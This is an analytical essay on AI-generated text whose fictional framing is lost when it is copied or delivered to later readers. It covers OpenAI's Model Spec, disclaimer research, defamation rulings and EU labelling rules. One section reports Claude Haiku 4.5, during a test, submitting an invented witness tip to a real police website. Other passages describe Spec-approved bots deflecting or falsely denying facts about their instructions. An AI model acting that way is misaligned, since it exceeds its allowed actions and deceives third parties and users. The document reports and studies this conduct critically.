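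Zheng and colleagues tested only single English sentences about somebody else's speech. They didn't test role-play, so a model that correctly excuses Robin may still lose track of its own role in a long story.

Users can adapt Moore's sentence into a rough test by imagining "but I don't believe that" after a line of role-play. A tutor could explain the aether in Darwin's voice and then add those words in its own voice, and students would learn from both statements. If the ship's surgeon told a user that a second blood pressure tablet was safe and then added the same words, the user would have good reason to consult a real doctor.

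## Text requested by one person and read by another

A user who asks a chatbot to play a ship's surgeon knows that its advice about leeches is part of a game. If the user pastes that advice into an email to a friend, the friend sees only the advice. The *requesting user* is the person who wrote the prompt. A *later reader* is anyone who reads the text without having seen the prompt.

In a chat, the prompt is usually what shows that a text is fiction. If a user types "Write a ghost story about the old bridge" and copies only the story, later readers don't see the request. Printed novels rarely have this problem because the cover stays with the book. Most people still recognise a ghost story within a few lines, so losing the prompt matters more when the text looks like something people usually believe.

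### What copying leaves behind

In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks for an argument that cities should restrict buildings to three storeys, and the model writes one. The user knows that it is one-sided and could have asked for the opposite case. Readers who found it on a neighbourhood website would take it for a resident's considered view. The request excuses only the one-sidedness. If the argument gives a figure for rents, both the user and those readers will take the figure as evidence, as they would in a debate speech.

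A devil's-advocate argument can mislead people even if all its facts are right. For example, a councillor who supports a new bridge might ask an AI for the strongest case against it, to prepare for a meeting. A colleague who finds the document in a shared folder may conclude that the councillor has changed sides.

The councillor might also ask for ten possible reasons why the old bridge collapsed, and one might be "Inspectors missed a crack in the east pier." Items in a brainstorm are often flat statements like this because a heading such as "Possible reasons" already marks them all as possibilities to look into. If someone pastes this item alone into an email, it reads as an accusation that the inspectors were negligent.

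Sample data is probably riskier than any of these. Programmers often ask for invented records to test software, such as 200 bridge inspections with dates, inspectors' names and crack widths to a tenth of a millimetre. The records have to resemble real ones for the test to be of much use. Readers of an essay may notice an odd tone, but a spreadsheet offers no such clue. A colleague who opens the file a year later will reasonably assume that somebody measured the cracks.

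The recipient of a generated letter isn't expected to see the prompt. A user who sends the letter under their own name adopts its claims, much as in proxy assertion. The danger is that the model may add details the user didn't supply. A model asked to complain to a landlord about a broken boiler may add "I have already called your office twice", since complaint letters often include something like it. The user knows whether this is true, but the landlord has to rely on the user.

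It helps if the assistant asks the user for facts before writing. In another of the Spec's examples, a user wants a Valentine's card for a husband. The approved reply asks about special memories, and the rejected one is a card full of generic love and gratitude. OpenAI objects only that a generic card would not advance the conversation, but the user's answer would also give the assistant facts to base the card on.

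### OpenAI's rule against lying

Under the 27 October 2025 version of the Spec, a model should not by default mislead "the user, developer, or third parties". The rule covers making intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding. It also forbids white lies, such as assuring a user who has cheated on a partner that the partner will forgive them.

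Context alone can override some of OpenAI's defaults. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. But only an explicit instruction from OpenAI, an application's developer or the user can override the rule against lying, because, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes" and an explicit instruction keeps any change transparent. Later readers can't see that instruction, however, so the change isn't transparent to them.

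Sometimes even the person typing can't see the instructions behind a reply. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to play a bot called Fred and to deflect questions about whether it is based on GPT-4, which it is. When a user asks, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure and is just a bot. The user can read the whole chat but not the developer's instruction, and so is in much the same position as a later reader. The user has asked a sincere question and can reasonably expect a true answer. OpenAI permits the deflection because the developer has the authority to order it, but adds that using a model's output to mislead others may violate its usage policies, which makes the developer responsible for any deception.

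Opinions can work in the same way. A developer may have the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this. The Spec goes further for instructions explicitly marked as confidential. In one example, the model falsely answers "NO" when a user asks whether it has recently seen a phrase that is in its instructions.

OpenAI published a newer version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and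 practice. Users can still explicitly override rules at this level, and weaker guidelines still yield to context.

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how closely models followed an earlier version. GPT-5 Thinking graded responses in 596 short conversations from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested. Guo and Wolfe list honesty and transparency among the areas that improved. They caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or frequency. The prompts were also simple and everyday, and none tested agents.

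The results also provide little evidence about how later readers would interpret the texts, because the grader saw the conversation along with each response. The grader could therefore pass an invented statistic that would mislead everyone who read it outside the conversation. To test for this, researchers could give a second grader only the response and ask which statements the response seems to present as true.

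### Whose expectation counts

The Spec includes a case of exactly this kind. A user who is writing a satirical news article about the economy asks the model to make up some official government statistics. In the approved reply, the model attributes to the Ministry of Finance the claims that unemployment fell to 2.3% last quarter and that inflation dropped by 50%. OpenAI comments, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth." Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

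1. A statement is a lie only if its audience can reasonably expect it to be true.
2. A user who asks for made-up statistics can't reasonably expect them to be true.
3. The user is the audience whose expectation counts.
4. So the model has not lied.

Lying seems to depend on the audience's reasonable expectations, as long as "expectation" means what people are entitled to expect and not what they predict. Customers of a notoriously crooked car dealer may predict that he will misstate the mileage, but he still lies to them when he does. Searle's explanation of why novelists aren't liars also supports this, since he thought conventions suspend the usual rules for readers of novels.

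This user also can't expect true figures, because they asked for invented ones. But the request doesn't cover everything in the reply. The user may still assume that the Ministry of Finance publishes unemployment figures, which in many countries it doesn't. A model has much less freedom with other requests. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay "with statistics" presumably wants real ones, and the Spec's ban on implicit overrides leads to the same conclusion.

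The premise that only the user's expectation counts is the hardest to accept. OpenAI's own rule protects third parties, and readers of the published satire are third parties. The article itself probably won't mislead them, because the headline and the jokes around the figures show that it is satire. But neither figure is absurd. Unemployment of 2.3% would be low but believable in some countries, so anyone who saw the sentence by itself, with the ministry's name attached, could reasonably take it for official news.

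OpenAI could reply that lying requires an intention to mislead, and that a model helping a satirist has no such intention towards the satirist's readers. This is a good defence of the comment as a claim about lying, but it doesn't show that the text is harmless, because a text can mislead people without anyone having lied. We should judge whether the model's reply was honest by what the requesting user expected, and judge what the text commits anyone to after it leaves the chat by what the later reader expects.

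### Who should supply the frame

The main argument for leaving the framing to the user who publishes the text is that the user knows where it will be used. OpenAI concedes that a model usually lacks information about a user's intent or the "downstream use" of its output. A model running inside another company's application also lacks the information to determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or what that person sees. Misplaced framing also does damage, since a note at the top of a file of sample data may crash the program meant to read it, and repeated labels spoil satire. Politicians have long employed speechwriters, and people hold the politician responsible for the speech.

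Relying on users to add a frame works when they think about what they are publishing. The freelancer behind the summer reading list of nonexistent books knew that AI had produced it and still didn't check it. Sample data often reaches later readers without anyone deciding to publish it, because somebody left the file in a folder. Users who want to deceive people won't add a frame. They could delete one that the model supplied, but they would have to do so deliberately, which would make it easier to assign blame. Adding a line is usually easy, whereas a later reader may have no way to find out what the prompt was.

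OpenAI's examples differ in whether the text itself includes a qualification. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved reply lists aspects of his rule that people might call effective. Its opening sentence also mentions that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths, so anyone who copies the opening copies the qualification too. The essay on building heights has no qualification. The difference seems sensible, because a reader who wrongly takes that essay as sincere is mistaken only about somebody's views on planning.

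How much of the frame a text should contain therefore depends on what a later reader could lose by misreading it, and on whether that reader could notice the mistake. Invented inspection records, for example, need a frame more than a persuasive essay does. The letter to the landlord needs none because the user will sign it, but the model should leave out the two phone calls or ask whether they happened.

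### A tip to the police

Both of these arguments assume that a person passes the text on, but a model can also deliver it directly. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved homicide through a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website.

The model sent the tip during an automated test, and nobody had asked it to. Its task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of those pages described the killing and included the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the instructions. They barred the model from buying anything, logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to submit forms in general.

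The model wrote that it might have information about the case: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It named a street that the page had mentioned, but the website gave no description of the perpetrator.

Within the test, these sentences were a kind of sample data, showing how somebody might complete the form. In the form, they became a report of fact. People use a tip form to tell detectives what they know about a crime, so detectives can reasonably take whatever arrives through it as a witness's account. The model could have typed "This is a test" in the box, but it didn't, and the word "example" appeared only in Anthropic's instructions.

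The wording fitted the genre well. A witness's authority comes from having been there, and "I recall seeing" is a claim to have been there. "Matching the description" suggests that the witness has compared a memory with a description the police published. The model also wrote that it "may" have information and asked the police to get in touch if it was relevant, as a conscientious person might if unsure whether a memory mattered.

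The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it in its test logs only on 28 September and told the police the following week. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If the spam filter had let the tip through, a detective might have spent days looking for a person nobody had seen.

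If only the requesting user's expectation counted, the tip would not have been a lie, because the people running the test had no reason to expect the model's examples to be true. That conclusion is hard to accept, and it is the best reason not to read OpenAI's comment about satire as a general rule. OpenAI's full rule against lying doesn't apply to Claude, but it would give a better answer, because the police were a third party and nobody had explicitly told the model to invent a witness.

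Responsibility can't fall on a user who published the text, because no person read it before it reached the police website. Anthropic set the task and gave the model access to live websites, so it is responsible for the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classifies the case as submitting "a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A copy of the form on a private server would have tested the same skill without sending anything to the police.

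Under the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Spec, a model in a similar situation should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects. The Philadelphia tip supports the objection, because submitting the form was the example task the model had chosen to perform rather than a side effect of it.

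## What disclaimers and labels achieve

If Claude had typed "This is a test" into the police tip form, detectives would have known there was no witness to look for. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would have helped them much less, because real witnesses also make mistakes.

### Four messages

Suppose a website publishes an article that says a bridge collapsed in 1987. Its owner could add any of four notices:

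- *"Made by AI"* tells readers how the text came about. It doesn't tell them whether anyone checked the date, since an editor may check a generated article carefully and a human one not at all.
- *"May contain errors"* tells them that something in the article could be wrong, but not what.
- *"This is fiction"* tells them to imagine the collapse and not to believe it, though they may still expect the river to be a real one.
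- *"This statement is unverified"*, placed beside the date, tells them that nobody has confirmed that detail. They can read the rest of the article as before.

Fiction notices and "unverified" notices directly affect which statements are presented as true. Under a fiction notice, most of the story's statements are no longer claims about the world. An "unverified" notice withdraws the implied claim that somebody checked a detail such as a date. "May contain errors" can at most make readers more tolerant of mistakes. "Made by AI" matters only through what readers infer from it about who or what stands behind the text.

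The wording of a label can change what people think it means. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews research in which people correctly took "AI generated" to describe how the content was made, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

### "Made by AI"

People trust a text slightly less when a label attributes it to AI. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling generated headlines this way lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.12 points on a six-point scale. Willingness to share them, also rated on a six-point scale, fell by a similar amount, but that drop was not statistically significant. People doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had written them without human help. Their doubts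 therefore seem to have been about whether a person stood behind the headlines. Someone who pictures a reporter using AI to shorten a headline has less reason to doubt it.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether these labels affect credibility. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests this may be partly because they relied on volunteers from online panels. Its own experiment used a high-quality probability sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article with the label. That half rated the article as less accurate, but the label had limited other effects.

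Labeling a text as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. This may be reasonable, since an argument is no worse for having come from a machine. But if the message includes a figure for what colleges earn from sport, readers need to know whether anyone looked it up, and they can't learn that from the label.

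### Text without a label

Putting credibility warnings on only some items also makes people find the others more believable, which psychologists call the *implied truth effect*. Readers may infer that someone checked the unlabelled items and found nothing wrong. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

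AI labels can have a similar effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on generated images reduced belief in the false claims that the images illustrated. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled ones. They treated "made by AI" as if it meant "false". If honest websites label their generated hotel reviews, a dishonest website that leaves the label off may therefore gain credibility.

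The effect of a label also depends on how common people think generated text is. Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and described some of them as AI-written. The AI description lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mix of human and AI profiles. If nearly all text eventually carries an AI label, readers may start to ignore it.

### "May contain errors"

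Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT's own notice in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Most of their 603 American participants read a one-sided AI-generated article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. One group then saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The article influenced them about as much as it did people who saw no notice.

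Another group first read a longer passage about how AI systems pick up biases and invent facts. These people trusted AI less in general, but the article still influenced them about as much. Perhaps they were ready to find errors but didn't know enough economics to recognise any.

In a second experiment, with 620 participants, the article included invented experts and statistics. This time some participants learned afterwards that fact-checkers had found its arguments misleading, and read the main criticisms of the theory. This reduced the article's influence, but the influence was no longer detectable only among people who had also read the passage about AI beforehand. Each group had only about 100 people, and both articles were about the same theory, but the results suggest that readers need to know what is wrong with a text, not just that something might be wrong.

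Other research has found similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people using AI for practical tasks, such as choosing a car or looking up a medical condition. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as readily with the "can make mistakes" notice as without it. People did better when they learned where a particular system tends to fail, or when an answer came with sources, which made it easier to check.

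A more alarming general warning can make people doubt true reports too. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video on how to make political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Others watched a video on making art with the same tools, or no video. All of them then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four generated and false, had happened.

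People who had watched the disinformation video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than people who had watched nothing. The increase was about the same for genuine and false items, so viewers were no better at telling the two apart. The effect was small, and a separate measure of each person's general bias towards answering "fake" did not differ significantly between the groups. All the groups were only slightly better than chance at this task, so more suspicion was unlikely to help them much.

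### Warnings about a particular item

A warning about one particular item works better, though not completely. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a video in which a local official, John Carter, seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. They replaced the actor's face with another man's. In the first experiment, 75 people learned beforehand that the video was a deepfake. Another 100 saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession.

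Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The average rating was 0.87 among those who saw the deepfake with a warning and −0.40 among those who couldn't hear the confession. Of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake, 28 still relied on what Carter said in it to conclude that he was guilty.

A second experiment, with 275 participants, compared this warning with a general one that deepfakes exist. People who saw the deepfake without a warning gave Carter a guilt rating of 2.14. The specific warning reduced this to 0.62 and the general one to 0.73. But the general warning didn't make people more likely to think this video was fake, and it also reduced the guilt rating for a genuine recording, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings about deepfakes.

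Carter was a fictional character, which complicates the results. Participants had to judge his guilt within a story, and they may have reasoned that a story containing a confession is probably about a guilty man. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. Previous deepfake studies had mostly used satirical videos already in circulation, which some participants might have recognised.

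The finding held up in a larger experiment with 1,250 people in Britain. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most of them then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and "likely to be false" clearly reduced belief in the politician's guilt. But people who had seen the warning still believed in his guilt more strongly than people who had never seen the video. Some of this remaining belief may be reasonable, because "likely to be false" means the accusation could still be true.

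There is less evidence on whether the label "this is fiction" prevents false beliefs. Readers in Marsh's research picked up false facts from stories they knew were fiction, so the label probably does more to stop people believing the invented events than the false background details.

### Whether a general disclaimer can cancel a claim

A company might argue that because the notice under its chat window warns users about errors, they have no right to take anything in the window as a claim.

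Someone who admits they may be wrong is still making a claim. "This text may contain errors" is compatible with "The bridge collapsed in 1987." Historians often write in a preface that their book is bound to contain mistakes, and philosophers have long puzzled over how they can rationally believe both this and every sentence in the book. Readers still take the historian to be making claims, and a reader who finds the wrong year for a bridge collapse can ask for a correction.

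Exact dates, quotations and citations also weaken the notice, because each new one gives readers another reason to think that somebody checked the text, while the notice does not change.

A general disclaimer can cancel the commitment to every statement it covers. If a line at the top of a spreadsheet reads "All these inspection records are invented", readers know not to treat any of the records as real, provided that nobody deletes the line or copies the records without it. If the line read "Some of these records may be wrong", an engineer would still rely on most of them. An error notice like this can lower the standard of accuracy expected, but each statement is still a claim about the world, and the notice doesn't release anyone from having to answer for it.

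The company's best reply is that someone who has seen the notice hundreds of times, and has often caught the chatbot inventing things, can't reasonably expect every answer to be reliable. A Georgia court accepted an argument much like this in 2025.

### How courts decide whether words state a fact

In US law, words can defame someone only if a reasonable reader could take them to state facts. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) quotes Georgia's version of the test, which asks whether the statement could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". *Hustler* magazine published a parody that described the preacher Jerry Falwell doing something outrageous. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, a jury found, in almost the same words as Georgia's test, that nobody could reasonably take the parody as fact. This test, like truth commitment, depends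 on what readers could reasonably believe.

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation.

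Riehl was unusually well placed to doubt the summary. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that he sat on the foundation's board and knew that chatbots invent things. OpenAI pointed out that he already had a copy of the complaint and had seen a press release about the case. He established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

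On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had no damages to recover. Walters's lawyer had argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. According to the ABA Journal, Cason replied that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake.

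Cason gave considerable weight to OpenAI's repeated general disclaimers, but she also relied on warnings specific to this summary. AEI, a US think tank, quotes her observation that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed. Riehl could therefore see that ChatGPT had summarised a document it could not have read. So the case doesn't establish that a general notice alone would have been enough.

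The ruling also concerns only one reader. If Riehl had published the summary, his readers would have seen neither the warnings nor the failed attempts. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, finds the outcome hard to dispute on the facts but doubts that the reasoning will last. As people come to trust AI more, courts may find it harder to hold that a reasonable user wouldn't take its answers as fact.

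The Munich Regional Court reached a very different result in 2026. It held Google directly responsible for false claims in an AI Overview, an AI-generated search summary, and ordered it to stop spreading them. The summary appeared when people searched Google for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond, followed by the word "scam". *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* quotes it as beginning, "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices." It went on to list subscription traps and poor customer service. The system had confused the publishers with other companies.

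The judges distinguished the Overview from ordinary search results because it combines material into a new text instead of listing links. Tech Newsday reports that they answered the argument that users can check the sources by noting that the summaries would lose much of their usefulness if users had to verify every statement and link. The same applies to the notice under a chat window, since a company that offers quick answers can hardly expect users to research each one themselves.

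The two rulings don't contradict each other. The Munich court applied German law, and its decision is preliminary and not yet final. The readers also differed, because Riehl knew the lawsuit well, while someone who searches for a publisher's name with the word "scam" presumably doesn't know whether the publisher is honest. An American court may have to consider this second kind of reader, because Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has sued Google over an Overview, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

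A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar defence outside defamation law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had given a customer misleading information. Blanchard and colleagues note that the tribunal held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark generated output so that software can detect it. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

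A voluntary code of practice, published in its final form on 10 June 2026, describes how to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that companies that sign it combine digitally signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks. These marks help platforms identify generated content, but readers see nothing unless someone adds a visible label.

Article 50 requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to put visible labels on two kinds of content. The first is deepfakes, which the law defines as realistic generated or altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. The second is generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give many examples, and the table adapts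 some of them.

| Generated item | Visible label |
|---|---|
| Summary of an article about a town council's decision, published without review | Required |
| The same summary after an editor has checked it and a publisher has taken responsibility | Not required |
| Chatbot's news summary that only the requesting user sees | Not required |
| Fantasy novel | Not required |
| Realistic video of a politician giving a speech | Required |
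| Realistic image of a politician in an obviously satirical scene | Required, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work |
| Image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | Not required |

The lighter duty for satire and fiction applies only to deepfakes, and only when audiences can easily tell what sort of work it is. If a work both informs and entertains, the European Commission treats it as informative, so a documentary with a faked scene will usually need the full label. There is no such rule for satirical text. An article with made-up unemployment figures, like the one in OpenAI's example, would need a label only if its purpose counted as informing the public.

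Under the guidelines, a person deciding whether a video they publish would falsely appear authentic must consider everyone who can reasonably be expected to see it, including children and others who are easily misled. The publisher's intentions make no difference. The guidelines cover more people than OpenAI's comment that a model isn't lying if the *user* doesn't expect the truth, but publishers don't have to consider people who see the video only because someone else passed it on.

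The compulsory label is the "made by AI" message, and readers can learn little from it alone about what to believe. The exception for edited text is more closely tied to whether someone vouches for the text's truth. For a text to qualify, someone with relevant knowledge must review its substance, which includes checking its facts, or a responsible editor must exercise equivalent control. A person or organisation must also take legal responsibility for publishing it, and readers must be able to find their name or role and contact details easily. A spelling check isn't enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI makes substantial changes after the review.

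Where publishers follow these rules, someone has checked and taken responsibility for any generated article on public affairs that has no label. Readers who learn this will have good reason to trust unlabelled articles more, so the implied truth effect is partly justified. But they can't tell whether a publisher has followed the rules, because a generated article that was posted unread and illegally left unlabelled looks the same as one that an editor checked carefully.

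## How a model should signal genre

After a text is written, publishers add the labels that Article 50 requires. A model can deal with a misleading form earlier, while it is writing and can still ask the user questions.

Imagine that a company asks a model for "a customer success story about Priya's bakery" to put on its website. The company sells accounting software, and mentions only that Priya has used it for a year and likes it. A model could work through the request in four steps:

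1. *Identify the genre and the likely readers.* A success story is a kind of testimonial. Its readers are business owners who are thinking of buying the software, and none of them will see the prompt.
2. *List the statements that the form presents as true.* These stories usually say that the customer had a certain problem, that the product saved her so many hours a month, and that she said the words in quotation marks.
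3. *Check which statements have backing.* The company has vouched for Priya, for the year and for her satisfaction. Nobody has supplied the problem, the hours or a quotation.
4. *Deal with each statement that has no backing.* The model can supply the backing by asking for Priya's figures. It can change the form, for example by writing a page on how a bakery might use the software. Or it can mark the gap with "[hours saved per month: ask Priya]".

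Supplying the backing is usually best, because buyers then learn something true. Changing the form works when nobody has the facts and readers can do without them. A marked gap suits a draft that somebody will finish, but not a page that goes straight onto a website. For a ghost story, the list in the second step may contain only a real town and its river, so the model can usually just write the story.

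The third step is the hardest, because a model may not be able to tell a fact it has learned from a guess that fits the genre. A cautious model would count a statement as backed only if the user supplied it, the model looked it up, or it is common knowledge. It would treat any other exact date, quotation or citation as missing. Users would lose some details that the model had remembered correctly, which seems acceptable in a testimonial but might not be in a pub quiz.

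### Signals that are already in the text

A *genre signal* is any feature, label or statement that lets readers identify what kind of text they are reading. Most are ordinary parts of the form, such as the place and date that open a news report. In *Finding Genre Signals in Academic Writing*, Omizo and Hart-Davidson (2016) describe repeated patterns of wording as signals that writer and reader share about the activity they are engaged in, an idea they base partly on Miller's.

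They had earlier built a program called the Hedge-o-Matic, which classifies passages as science or not science. It looks for hedges such as "may" and "suggests", and it works because scientists hedge consistently. But it would presumably classify an AI-generated abstract full of hedges as science too, since it checks the wording and not the evidence.

In *Simulated Social Action*, Banting (2025) found a similar gap in longer texts. She asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude to write an original research article on *Anne of Green Gables* as an English professor would. All three signalled the genre well by producing the kinds of argument that literary critics make. Banting argues that the articles still failed to do what criticism does, because a critic responds to a particular novel and to what other critics have actually written about it.

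Any warning a model adds therefore competes with signals that make the text look genuine. Later research on AI-generated writing proposes measuring genre signals by their *stability*, *frequency* and *periodicity*. These mean, roughly, how consistently a feature appears in a genre, how often it appears in a text, and how regularly it recurs. In a news report, the opening place and date appear once, while phrases like "police said" recur every few sentences.

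The measures describe existing genres, but they can also help in designing a warning. A stable warning has the same form and meaning every time, so readers learn to recognise it. Frequency and periodicity matter because people copy parts of texts. If a file of invented bridge inspections has a warning only in its first line, a colleague who copies rows 40 to 60 won't see it. Giving every bridge in the file a name like "TEST BRIDGE 47" puts a warning in each row.

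Radio broadcasters faced this problem before chatbots existed. Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* presented a Martian invasion as a series of news bulletins, and listeners who tuned in late missed the opening announcement that it was a play. The Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, later stated that a similar programme might violate its policy unless the station announced that it was fictional (recounted in FCC, 1991).

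*Broadcast hoaxes* (2024), the current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids stations to broadcast false information about a crime or catastrophe if they know it is false, can foresee that it will cause substantial public harm, and do cause such harm. The rule presumes that a programme poses no foreseeable harm if a disclaimer clearly describes it as fiction and is presented in a way that is "reasonable under the circumstances". One announcement at the start of an hour of realistic bulletins hardly seems reasonable. The rule doesn't cover chatbots, but someone who receives two paragraphs of a generated news story is in much the same position as a listener who tuned in late.

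### Choosing a signal

The table compares six ways to signal genre. The entries are judgements about ordinary use.

| Signal | Who sees it | Does it survive copying? | Cost to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence before the text | The requesting user | Rarely, because people copy only what follows it | Almost none |
| A placeholder, such as "[source needed]" | Anyone who reads that passage | Yes, until someone fills it in or deletes it | Low in a draft, high in a finished piece |
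| An obviously invented name | Anyone who reads a passage containing it | Yes | Low in sample data, high in realistic fiction |
| A change of voice on leaving a role | The user in the chat | Poorly, because a single copied line has nothing to contrast with | A short interruption |
| Separate areas for fiction and answers | Users of that application | No | None to the text, but the developer has to build them |
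| Metadata in the file | Software, and people whose software displays it | Often with the whole file, but not with pasted text | None to the text |

The signals that disrupt the work least mostly reach only the user who requested it, who often needs them least. They are still useful inside the chat. If a model has been playing a ship's surgeon and the user asks about a real blood pressure tablet, the user needs to know when the factual answer begins. A change of voice or a separate panel can make this clear. Truthfulness amplification also depends on this boundary between fiction and factual claims.

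An invented name signals fiction only if readers can tell that it is invented. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked several models for biographies of fictional experts without suggesting a name. Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds of 30 responses. Real people have that name, and nothing about it suggests that it is invented. Brzozowski and Chung found Elena Vasquez presented online as a volcano expert, a clinic's social worker and other things, and could not trace a real person behind any of these roles.

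The name has also appeared in false news. After US Border Patrol agents killed a nurse named Alex Pretti in January 2026, a rumour spread on Facebook that he had lost his job over misconduct allegations. According to Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, the rumour's supposed source was an executive director called Elena Vasquez, but the fact-checking site Snopes reported that she was not a real person.

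Newer Claude models use the name much less, and Claude Opus 4.7 used it in only 10% of responses. This makes generated text harder to trace, but a different name that sounds just as ordinary misleads readers equally well. In sample data, "Dr Ann Example of Placeholder University" would be better.

Even an obvious joke can't signal that a text is fiction if readers never reach it. Almira Osmanović Thunström's experiment used papers about an invented disease, usually spelled "bixonimania", that contained several such jokes. According to Mind Matters, they included thanks to a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", a funding credit to a "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation", and the statement that "this entire paper is made up". Chatbots still described the disease as real. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the papers as legitimate sources in a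 peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their article.

Readers who came across the disease in a chatbot's answer or in that article's references couldn't see the jokes in the acknowledgements. A warning in the title would have appeared in every full citation. The disease's name was meant as a clue, because doctors use "-mania" only for psychiatric conditions and this one supposedly affected the eyes, but few patients would have the medical training to recognize it.

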